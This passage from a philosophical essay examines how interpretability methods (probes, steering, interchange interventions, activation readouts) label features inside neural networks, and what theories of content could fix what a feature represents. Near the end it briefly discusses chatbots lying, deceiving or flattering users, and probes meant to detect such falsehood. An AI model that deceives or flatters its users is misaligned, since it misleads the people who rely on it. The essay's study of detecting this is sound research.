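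They then trained autoencoders on real language models but held some parts at or near their random starting values. In one version, no direction could turn more than about 37 degrees from where it began, a small turn in a space where two random directions are usually almost at right angles. On Gemma, these restricted autoencoders scored about as well as normal ones: 0.87 against 0.90 for automated descriptions, 0.69 against 0.72 for probes that used single features, and 0.73 against 0.72 for using features to edit what the model said about particular facts. So a feature may have a fitting description and even help control the output when its direction is largely set by the autoencoder's random starting values.

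### Steering and patching

Researchers also change activations to find out what a feature does, which observing its activity can't show. Steering adds a direction to the activations while the network runs. Ablation removes a feature's contribution. Activation patching replaces some activations with those the network produced for a different input. These methods resemble the experiments on MT in which neuroscientists stimulated or inactivated cells and watched what the monkey did.

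These experiments can show that a feature affects the output, which no collection of passages can. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) give an example: if a chatbot refuses requests more often when researchers change the activations at a certain layer, those activations influence refusal under the conditions tested. But this doesn't show that the researchers have found the mechanism of refusal, or that the change would have the same effect on a new kind of prompt. Joshi and colleagues cite cases in which a probe accurately detected a property but steering along the same direction had no reliable effect. In other cases, removing a circuit suppressed a behaviour on the test prompts, but the result didn't hold elsewhere.

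A feature's effect on the output may also fit more than one label. Suppose that adding a feature's direction makes the chatbot refuse a request for a cake recipe. The feature might represent that the request is harmful, or that a refusal is coming next. If harmful requests normally lead to refusals, both labels fit the result. To tell them apart, a researcher would need to check whether the feature activates on harmful requests that the chatbot answers and on harmless ones that it refuses. The examples that activate a feature most strongly can support a label based on its causes, but steering alone only supports a label based on its effects.

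### Interchange interventions

An interchange intervention compares a network with a specific proposal about how it works. Suppose a network is given a left pair and a right pair of cards, and has to identify cases where both pairs match or neither does. One possible algorithm checks whether the left pair matches, then whether the right pair does, and then compares the two results.

In the cards 7, 7, 3, 5, the left pair matches and the right pair doesn't, so the algorithm outputs "no". In 2, 9, 4, 4, the left pair doesn't match. If we run the algorithm on the first set of cards but insert its left-pair result from the second, neither pair counts as matching and the output becomes "yes". We then run the network on both sets. Some of its activations supposedly represent whether the left pair matches. We replace these activations in the first run with their values from the second, and check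 whether the network also outputs "yes". The score is the proportion of such swaps for which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

This test is demanding because the network must give the right answer for a combination that neither input contained. But the researcher has to decide where in the activations to look. The answer about the left pair may not be stored in any particular neurons, so researchers usually train a map that converts the activations into new coordinates, swap some of those coordinates, and convert the result back. The simplest maps are rotations, which are linear.

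Geiger and colleagues use an example to show how much a map can change. Their device stores only whether the left pair matches and the final answer, not whether the right pair matches. But the right pair matches exactly when the two stored values agree, so we can redescribe the device as storing one answer for each pair. To swap the answer for the left pair alone, we may then have to change both stored values. They warn that looser restrictions on such maps may allow too many claims about what a system represents.

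In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the map is unrestricted, a network that solves a task can be matched perfectly to any algorithm that solves it, under a few assumptions. The main ones are that every layer keeps different inputs distinct, that every layer can lead to every possible output, and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order. Roughly, the activations then contain enough information for a map to identify the input, compute what the algorithm would output after the swap, and set the activations to produce that output. A perfect match can therefore result from computation in the map rather than in the network.

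The proof shows that such a map exists, but not that anyone could find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained maps and tested them on new examples. With their most complex map, a small network with random weights reached over 80 per cent agreement with the matching-pairs algorithm. They also tested Pythia models on sentences in which one person gives something to another and the task is to name the recipient. The proposed algorithm for this task tracks the order in which the two names appear. With a complex map, its agreement with randomly initialised models was 100 per cent. They could also align the algorithm with the 31-million- and 70-million-weight models, which never learned the task even after full training.

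Linear maps were more informative because, in the 410-million-weight model, they came close to perfect agreement only after the model had learned the task. So the method can distinguish a trained network from a random one if we assume that networks encode information linearly. Without that assumption, Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose how complex a map to allow. The case for "mine" over "black" in Othello-GPT relies on a similar preference for linear codes, though researchers could also change that network's moves by adding vectors to its internal state.

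### Reading activations out in ordinary language

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys several recent methods that produce a description directly from the activations. The logit lens applies a language model's final step to the activations of an earlier layer, to see which word the model would predict from them. Patchscopes inserts activations from one run into a different prompt, such as a request to describe something, and lets the model continue. LatentQA trains a language model to answer questions about activations, such as what the user seems to want.

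These methods don't require a researcher to think of the label first. But a language model that reads activations is a flexible probe with extensive knowledge of its own. If the activations preserve most of a user's message, that model can infer from the message that the user is angry, whether or not the network being studied did. An obvious control is to measure how well one can answer the same questions from the message alone.

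In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) applied this control to studies in which language models seemed to report on their own activations. In one study, researchers sorted a model's responses to short moral stories into two groups by its internal activations, and the model learned from examples to predict the group. Singh and colleagues found that simple probes predicted the groups just as well from the numbers that encode the words before the first layer processes them. When they used groups unrelated to the stories' meaning, the model did little better than always choosing the larger group.

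In another study, models had to predict how strongly their own processing favoured a fact they had learned over a false statement in the prompt. With three possible answers, Gemma 3 27B was right about the learned fact 48 per cent of the time, but a probe given only the names of two things mentioned in the question was right 57 per cent of the time. Such reports might still be true, but they give no reason to think the model consulted its own activations to make them.

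### Tampering or just large activations

The control from the input doesn't apply when researchers change the activations directly. In a 2025 study, Lindsey added directions for particular concepts to the activations of Anthropic's Claude models, and the models could sometimes report that something had been added. One plausible label for whatever produced these reports is "detector of interference with the model's own processing".

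Singh and colleagues argue that a much simpler mechanism could produce the same reports. Suppose a rule prints "my activations were altered" whenever the overall size of the activations exceeds 8. Activations of (3, 4) have size √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the rule prints nothing. Adding (5, 2) gives (8, 6), which has size 10, so the rule correctly prints the message, even though it measures only size.

In Lindsey's experiment, the model's state was unusual in exactly the trials where the experimenter had interfered with it, so the model's accuracy couldn't show whether it detected interference or just an unusual state. Singh and colleagues therefore added trials in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards a concept, without any interference in the activations. A detector of anything unusual should report interference in these trials too, while a detector of interference should not. The four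 open-weight models they tested often reported interference when there had been none, even after instructions to distinguish the two cases. This counts against labelling the mechanism in those models "interference". Singh and colleagues couldn't repeat Lindsey's test on the original Claude model because they didn't have access to that model.

A model using only the simple rule about size could still pass this test if adding a direction made the activations larger and the prompt didn't. An experimenter could deal with that by shrinking the altered activations back to their usual size. In the example, (8, 6) would become (4, 3), which has the same size as the original activations, 5, but a different direction from them. If the model still reported interference, size alone couldn't explain the report, though some other sign of tampering might. Singh and colleagues say that we would ultimately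 also need evidence about how the model is organised internally.

### Which labels the evidence can separate

Joshi and colleagues use the term "equivalence class" for hypotheses that the available tests can't tell apart. They compare two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Looking at the filings and weighing them won't reveal the difference, but a magnet will. Each method of labelling likewise separates some rival labels and leaves others together:

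| Method | Rival labels it can separate | Rival labels it can leave together |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | "Mine" and "black" | "Used by the network" and "merely recoverable" |
| Flexible probe | "Board recoverable" and "board not recoverable", given a random network for comparison | "Mine" and "black" |
| Strongest examples and descriptions | "Dogs" and "tax law" | "People who train others" and "the word 'trainers'" |
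| Steering and patching | "Affects refusal" and "has no effect on refusal" | "Harmful request" and "refusal coming next" |
| Interchange interventions with linear maps | "Left pair matches" and labels that predict different results from a swap | Labels that predict the same results for every swap tested |
| Interchange interventions with unrestricted maps | Almost none | Intermediate steps of different algorithms for the same task |
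| Readings in ordinary language | Labels that give different answers to the reader's questions | "Worked out by the network" and "worked out by the reader" |

Better inputs can distinguish between many of the remaining pairs of labels. A passage about trainers, the shoes, tests the label "people who train others", and a harmful request that the chatbot answers tests the label "refusal coming next". Combining methods also helps. Nanda and colleagues, for example, used probes to find the direction for "mine" and then used that direction to change the network's moves.

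Some competing labels will fit the results equally well for every input and intervention that researchers can try. Othello-GPT received only lists of moves, so its states might represent discs on a board, or only facts about which moves can follow others. Both labels fit the evidence because every legal sequence of moves determines both the board and the legal replies, and changing the represented board changes the replies the network predicts. More interventions of the same kind would make us surer of how the network works, but we would also need a theory of content to choose between these labels.

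## What could fix the content of a network feature

A network has weights, inputs, outputs, a training history and makers who wanted something from it. If a feature inside the network represents anything, it must do so because of facts about these things or about the world around the network. Philosophers trying to identify those facts have mostly adapted theories made for animals.

Giunti and Garavaglia (2026), in *From the Transformer to a Formal Semantics of Coordinated Transformations*, separate three easily confused questions: which interpretation we assign to a network's states, what makes an interpreted state represent anything, and what makes it represent one thing rather than another. They answer the first formally and leave the other two open. Someone could therefore interpret every vector in a network consistently without showing that any of them represents anything. Theories of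 content are meant to answer the third question.

### Huskies and snow

Suppose a team trains a network to identify huskies in photographs. By accident, every husky in the training set stands on snow, and no other training picture contains snow. The trained network classifies pictures like these perfectly. The team finds a feature that is active for exactly the husky pictures, and when they suppress it, the network stops answering "husky", so they label the feature "husky".

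A colleague then tries some new photographs:

| Picture | Mean activation |
|---|---|
| Husky on snow | 0.9 |
| Snow with no dog | 0.8 |
| Husky on grass | 0.1 |

Removing the dog from the snowy picture lowers the mean by only 0.1, while replacing the snow with grass lowers it by 0.8. Suppose the network outputs "husky" whenever the feature is above 0.5. It would then output "husky" for an empty snowfield.

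It is tempting to conclude that the feature represented snow all along. The new photographs do show what activates the feature now. But they are also what we would expect if the feature represents huskies and is bad at detecting them, in which case the 0.8 is a false alarm and the 0.1 is a miss. The main candidates for what fixes content give different answers:

| What fixes the content | Content of the feature | Its activity for snow alone |
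|---|---|---|
| Information, measured on the new pictures | Snow | Correct |
| Information, measured on the training pictures | "Husky" and "snow" tie | Unsettled |
| Use | Husky | Error |
| Training, by what made the answers right | Husky | Error |
| Training, by what the feature came to respond to | Snow | Correct |
| Causal role in an algorithm | Snow | Correct |
| The meaning of the English word "husky" | Husky for the answer, unclear for the feature | The answer is wrong |
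| Nothing beyond an investigator's purposes | Whichever is more useful | Whichever is more useful |

### Information and use

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, measures information as the drop in uncertainty about one thing when we learn another. If half the training pictures show huskies, we start with one bit of uncertainty about whether a given picture shows one. Looking at the feature removes all of that uncertainty, and all of the uncertainty about snow too.

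With the new pictures, the feature carries more information about snow than about huskies. Suppose the three kinds of picture are equally common and individual activations stay close to their means. Whether the feature is above 0.5 then gives 0.92 bits of information about snow, the maximum possible, and only 0.25 bits about huskies. An active feature also makes a husky less likely, lowering the probability from two in three to one in two.

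So a theory based on information has to specify which pictures count. Chalmers notes that some such theories rely on correlations in the environment where a system evolved or learned, and others on correlations in its present environment.

Use favours "husky", because the feature's activity makes the network answer "husky", and if that behaviour is directed at anything, it is directed at huskies. Chalmers combines the two principles, giving the central role to something like information in perception and to use in thought. A feature that responds to photographs is closer to perception, so his approach would probably favour "snow". But that depends on how we divide perception from thought in a network that only labels pictures.

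The philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed a more exact combination in 2023. On her account, which Yetman sets out, a pattern of activations represents a property, relative to a task, if it meets three conditions:

1. **Information:** The activations carry information about the property.
2. **Use:** The system uses that information to perform the task.
3. **Misrepresentation:** The activations could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property for some input.

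If the task is to label pictures like those in the training set, "husky" and "snow" both seem to pass. The feature carries full information about each, the network needs the feature to give its answers, and either content could sometimes be mistaken, since white sand might activate the feature. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, report Harding's argument that a well-known method of intervention, iterative null space projection, fails to distinguish a proposed content from a confounding one. The method deletes whatever in the activations lets a linear probe predict a property. Here, deleting whatever predicts huskies in the training pictures would also delete whatever predicts snow.

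If the task also includes huskies on grass, the information the network uses is mostly about snow. The conclusion about what the feature represents therefore depends on which pictures the task includes.

Chalmers regards the third condition more as a test that any theory of content should pass than as something that determines content. The husky case supports this view. The condition rules out "whatever activates this feature" as the content, because the feature could then never misrepresent anything, but it doesn't determine whether the feature represents huskies or snow.

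Yetman drops the condition and also objects to making representation relative to a task. A map of Toronto helps its owner get from any point in the city to any other, not just from Union Station to the Eaton Centre. A map that gets only the highways right works as well as an accurate one for a driver who stays on the highways, so accuracy and inaccuracy don't explain success and failure by themselves. On Yetman's account, a state represents a thing if it carries information about the thing, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the thing, and the state helps cause that behaviour. Behaviour is robust if it persists when the circumstances change slightly.

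The network's husky-related behaviour breaks down when the ground changes from snow to grass. Its response to snow is much more consistent, and Yetman doesn't require robust behaviour to be successful. For example, a person who always holds the map the wrong way round will robustly get lost. So "snow" seems to meet Yetman's conditions, if answering "husky" to snow counts as behaviour related to snow. But Yetman offers these conditions as sufficient and takes no position on whether they are necessary, so "husky" could fail them and still be the right content.

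### Selection by training

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, report an argument by Mollo and Millière that training, like natural selection in animals, can give an internal state the function of representing one thing, because training is a form of selection through learning. If the state becomes active in response to anything else, that activity is an error.

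Training strengthened the husky feature because it helped the network answer correctly, and "husky" was correct when the picture showed a husky. If this history gives the feature its function, the feature represents huskies, and its 0.8 for an empty snowfield is a mistake. The colleague's photographs came after training, so they can't change what training selected, just as the researcher's lead pellets couldn't change what fed the frog's ancestors. The photographs show how badly the feature performs its function when conditions change.

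If content depends on what a mechanism was selected for responding to, as Neander holds, the same training history also supports the view that the 0.8 correctly represents snow. The network got its answers right by responding to the snow, and training never penalised it for ignoring the dog. The mistake comes later, when the network moves from snow to the answer "husky". So a theorist who relies on training history can count the 0.8 as either an error or a correct representation.

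### Causal role and structure

Geiger and colleagues suggest that a state inside a network can get its content from the step it carries out in an algorithm. Two simple algorithms match the husky network's answers on every training picture. One answers "husky" if it finds a husky, and the other does so if it finds snow. Only the second also matches the network's answers on the new pictures. An interchange intervention could confirm that the feature carries out the check for snow. If we copied the feature's activation from the run on the empty snowfield into the run on a husky on grass, the network should switch its answer to "husky".

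This favours "snow", but only because we have already said what the pictures show and what the answers mean. Geiger and colleagues assume that inputs and outputs have contents, set aside how they get them, and ask what follows for the steps in between. A causal role can then give those steps content, but it doesn't have to supply the content of the inputs or outputs.

Geiger and colleagues also discuss how far a content should generalise. Suppose a child can tell whether two faces have matching expressions but fails when the faces are replaced with arrows. They would conclude that, at best, the child's internal state represents sameness within a limited domain. Someone could likewise defend the team's original label by saying that the feature represents huskies within the domain of the training pictures. But Geiger and colleagues prefer descriptions that predict what a system will do with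 new inputs, and "snow" does that much better.

Other theories appeal to structure. Lässig (2025), in *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, tested how much we can learn from a network's internal structure without giving it any inputs. He trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits, shuffled their ten output neurons, and tried to work out from the weights alone which neuron stood for which digit. For each pair of neurons, he measured how similar their incoming weights were, then compared the pattern of similarities with the average from five networks whose digits he knew.

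The method identified every output neuron in all ten test networks trained with dropout, which switches off random units during training. In networks trained in the standard way, it identified 38 per cent of output neurons, although these networks recognised digits about as well. Guessing would identify 10 per cent. With only two neurons, the method did no better than chance, because swapping them leaves the similarity between them unchanged.

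Lässig connects these results with the idea that content is narrow. The weights are good evidence of content, but reading them required outside information, which came from the five networks whose digits were already known. If another script used the same ten shapes to stand for sounds, a network trained on it could have exactly the same weights, and Lässig's method would identify its neurons as digits. The structure seems to settle at most that a neuron represents one shape among ten, not that it represents the number three.

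### Borrowed meanings and glosses

The network's answer is an English word, and "husky" means what it does because of how English speakers use it. Chalmers, citing Mandelkern and Linzen, suggests that language models arguably inherit the meanings of the natural language they use. If the answer "husky" inherits its meaning in this way, it is false of the empty snowfield whatever happens inside the network. Cappelen and Dever's *Making AI Intelligible* (2021) is about the wider question of what could give an AI system's states content.

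That doesn't yet give the feature any content, because a feature isn't a word and nobody speaks with it. We could add that a feature inherits the content of the answer it causes, but that principle is about use.

Someone who follows Egan will treat both labels as glosses. We use "husky" to help explain why the network did well on the training pictures and "snow" to help explain why it did badly afterwards. The activations and their effects are the same under either label, and on this view there is no further fact about which label is correct.

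### Two networks with identical weights

Suppose a second team wants to find snow on mountain roads and uses the same photographs as the first team. They label each picture 1 if it shows snow and 0 if it doesn't, whereas the first team labeled it by whether it showed a husky. Because the pictures with snow are exactly the ones with huskies, the two sets of labels are identical. If both teams start from the same random weights, take the pictures in the same order and use hardware that repeats its arithmetic exactly, their networks will end up with the same weights.

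This is the variation test with an unusually good control. If content depends only on weights and activations, the two features must have the same content. The contents could differ if they depend on present surroundings and one network is used in a kennel and the other beside a road.

Theories based on training history differ on this case. Training computes how each weight should change to reduce the errors, and those computations were the same for both teams. If selection consists only in those computations, the two features have the same function. If it also matters what the ones and zeros were for, the first team's feature represents huskies and is wrong about the empty snowfield, while the second team's represents snow and is right. The difference would then lie in the intentions of the people who labeled the photographs, just as what a fuel gauge represents plausibly depends on its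 maker's intentions.

We could tell the two networks apart by reading the teams' written plans, but not by any experiment on the weights. The plans are evidence of what each team intended, which helps fix the feature's content if purposes matter, but not if only weights and activations do.

A third network might get the same weights from a random number generator, without training, which would put it in Swampman's situation. *The Concept of Representation in ML* recommends Shea's answer for artificial systems because it doesn't require evolution. But a network whose weights no longer change can't learn from feedback, as Swampman can from the moment he exists. If the network ever acquired content on Shea's view, it would presumably be because people kept using it when it worked.

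### When the only input is text

A language model trained only on text never receives a photograph of a husky, so its features might represent dogs or just the word "husky" and the words that appear near it. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) argues that if representing something means carrying information about it, no special barrier prevents a language model from representing the world. People see huskies and write about them, and their words affect the model's activations. A feature that correlates with the word will therefore correlate with the dogs too, though less closely.

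This depends on a looser relation than Dretske's indication, since novels and false reports mention huskies that aren't there. The feature still correlates with huskies despite such texts, but it also correlates with what the writer believed, the word and, most closely, the letters. Correlation alone therefore doesn't determine which of these the feature represents.

Training history doesn't obviously make the "husky" feature represent dogs either. Next-word training rewards correct predictions whether the text is true or false, so by that standard the feature isn't malfunctioning when it activates during an invented story. Later training that rewards true answers might give the same feature a further function. Chalmers points out that a pure language model acts mainly by producing words, and says it is tricky to tell whether its attitudes are mainly about words or also about the world. He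 thinks it can at least represent some of the world's structure.

A 2022 experiment by Patel and Pavlick, which Yetman describes, shows both the strength and the limits of this idea. They gave a language model sixty examples in its prompt that paired colour names with numerical codes, all from one part of the spectrum, and then asked it to name codes from another part. The right name was among its three most likely answers 34 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent when the pairs were random. They then rotated the whole set, so that every name went with a new code but the relations between the colours stayed the same. The model did just as well, at 36 per cent. It had evidently learned something about how colours are related, but it needed the examples in the prompt to settle which code was red.

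A model's words could refer to things in the world by inheriting their meanings from the people who wrote its training texts. If Earth and Twin Earth had produced the same texts by 1750, letter for letter, and someone trained a model on each collection in the same way, the two models would have identical weights. But if the models inherit their meanings, one model's "water" refers to H2O and the other's to XYZ.

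Chalmers suggests that interpretability researchers could deal with such cases by including facts about the environment in what they study, by restricting themselves to narrow content, or by using a description such as "the clear liquid around here" where they lack the relevant facts. The description works almost as well as those facts for predicting what either model will write. Inherited meaning applies more naturally to the words a model produces than to its features, because a feature that is active for "water", "eau" and "agua" doesn't belong to any of those languages.

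### How far the lesson from Marr carries over

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues reported a feature in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet that was active for mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and for pictures of it. As Beckmann and Queloz explain, these responses alone would also fit the labels "bridge" and "famous landmark". The researchers therefore checked that the feature was most active only when that particular bridge was present. They needed to know about bridges and landmarks to choose test inputs that would separate the labels, just as Marr needed to know about surfaces and light.

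The lesson from Marr applies here. Researchers use facts about the world to choose a feature's label, but those facts don't necessarily make the feature represent what it does. Beckmann and Queloz also argue that any model that learns to predict data efficiently will have internal states that correlate with whatever produced the data, so even a very specific correlation with the bridge doesn't show that a state represents it.

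The comparison is inexact because a network's developers can list every training example and read the objective in the code, whereas nobody has a record of what caused visual states in the home environment to which Burge ties their content. If content depends on training history, developers can look up the facts that fix it, and the evidence is much less likely to mislead them. Yet the husky team could read its whole training set and find only that huskies and snow always appeared together. People can know the full history and still disagree about which parts of it matter.

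The other difference is that it is less clear what counts as success for a network than for vision. Burge's argument from Marr depends on an account of what vision is for, and Marr had one. The husky network's task might be to reduce errors on the training set, to recognise huskies anywhere, or to do whatever its users want. If the task is to reduce training errors, the feature is right on every training picture under either content, so success on that task can't determine which content the feature has. Geiger and colleagues observe that a machine learning task usually extends well beyond the examples anyone has listed, and that people often have only a vague and partial idea of what it includes.

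Researchers also study many networks because they suspect something is wrong. The colleague who photographed huskies on grass wanted to explain a failure. An investigator looking for faults, unlike Burge's scientist in the world of cracks, doesn't need a content that makes the system mostly right. Burge's argument from the aims of a science therefore gives less support to any particular content here than it did in Marr's case.

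### Claims that need content

Many useful claims about the husky network don't depend on any theory of content. When the feature is above 0.5, the network will answer "husky". If engineers suppress the feature, the network will stop giving that answer. When the input is an empty snowfield, it will give an answer that its users count as wrong. These claims concern correlations, causal effects and the users' standard for the answers, and they would still be true if the feature represented nothing.

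"The network mistook the snow for a husky" could mean that something inside the network represented a husky and was wrong. But if the feature represents snow, it was right about the picture, and the error came from what the network did next. The engineers can probably ignore the difference, since they would add photographs of huskies on grass to the training set either way.

The question of what an internal state represents is harder to ignore when someone says that a chatbot lied. Williams and colleagues explain that, on standard definitions, lying means asserting something one doesn't believe, and deceiving means intentionally causing a false belief. A false output isn't enough for either, because jokes, fiction and honest mistakes can be false too. In their 2023 paper *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes to read from a language model's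 activations whether a statement was true. Levinstein and Herrmann replied that such probes generalised poorly, and that a state carrying information about truth is a belief only if the system uses it in a way that fits its content.

Even if a probe detected false outputs perfectly, that wouldn't show that the model represented them as false. A probe that only correlates with false outputs could still be useful for flagging them. But if every false statement in its training set was also unusual, it might be detecting unusual statements, as the husky feature detected snow.

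We could instead define deception by its effects on users, so that a chatbot deceives if it persistently misleads them. That definition doesn't require internal content. But as Williams and colleagues point out, people who hope to detect deception from inside a model are assuming a richer definition, one that depends on the model's internal states as well as its behaviour.

Chalmers argues that safety often depends on distinctions that a list of active concepts doesn't capture. For example, the concepts "kill" and "humans" occur both in an instruction to kill humans and in an instruction not to. Similarly, a system might represent lenders' frequent refusal of a certain group as a fact about the world or as a goal. A feature labelled "sycophancy", however, may be active whenever a model flatters its user even though the model doesn't represent sycophancy. Someone who only wants to predict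 flattery can still use that feature.

The same problem arises for claims about whole models. In 2024 Huh and colleagues found that as models get larger and better, they increasingly agree about which inputs are similar. They suggested, in what they called the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that the models are converging on the structure of a single reality. *The Concept of Representation in ML* accepts that researchers can measure such agreement without a theory of content, but argues that they need one to conclude that the models represent reality. Agreement doesn't make models right, since two husky networks trained on the same photographs would agree that an empty snowfield is very similar to a husky on snow.

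### Doing without a theory of content

Richmond, in *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, argues that neuroscientists can use representations to explain things without anyone settling what representation is. On his account, thinking of a system as representing something helps us build models of its causes. For example, someone who found a computer on a beach would understand it faster by treating its voltages as ones and zeros. Historians do something similar with the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device that calculated astronomical cycles. They describe a pin in a slot as representing an irregularity in the Moon's motion, and from this they know which relationship the part has to mirror.

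Richmond treats disputes about content as disputes about which model to use. For example, activity in a mouse's hippocampus correlates with both where the mouse is and where it is about to turn. It correlates with the turn only because mice tend to move to one side as they prepare to turn, so researchers have good reason to model the activity in terms of location. On this view, a misrepresentation is a case that departs from the pattern the model is meant to capture, much as a mineralogist calls a crystal imperfect when it departs from the ideal structure.

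Richmond writes about brains, but the approach suits networks well. When we model how the husky network succeeds with pictures of sled dogs, we can treat the feature's response to an empty snowfield as an error. To explain why the network fails elsewhere, we can instead model the feature as a response to snow.

Robert Cummins, by contrast, calls the unexplained use of content in psychology an "explanatory loan". He holds that if nobody can give a satisfactory account of representation, theories that rely on it are to that extent ill founded. Richmond replies that Cummins assumes such theories work by ascribing a special property to parts of the brain. An ecologist can explain a fall in fish numbers by a loss of trees, even though biologists have no good definition of "fish" or "tree".

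Representational explanations are useful, but that doesn't show that we need a theory of content before we can give them. Chalmers says that a description of a system's algorithm might predict everything the system does and still be too hard for people to follow, fail to explain why the system acted, and miss important generalisations. Yetman borrows Shea's example of a squirrel that reaches a bird feeder in many different conditions. The squirrel's goal and its sense of place explain all of these successes together, whereas a purely physical explanation would be different each time. Richmond can accept both points, because they only give us reason to describe systems in terms of representations.

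A better reply starts from claims whose truth shouldn't depend on an investigator's interests. Suppose a developer and a regulator examine the same feature in a chatbot. The developer, modelling how the chatbot summarises documents, dismisses some of the feature's activity as noise. The regulator, modelling how it misleads customers, takes the same activity to represent that a statement is false. Each model may serve its purpose, but a customer who asks whether the chatbot lied wants an answer that doesn't depend on which model was used.

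Richmond could say that the developer and the regulator should compare their models by ordinary scientific standards, such as how much each predicts and how well it fits with everything else they know. Those standards will often be enough, as they were with the mice. They won't be enough for the two networks with identical weights, because any causal model that is accurate for one is accurate for the other. Richmond can still describe the networks differently when we want to explain different abilities, such as finding huskies in one case and finding snow in the other. But someone who says that only the first network's feature misrepresents the empty snowfield, whatever we want to explain, relies on a theory of content.
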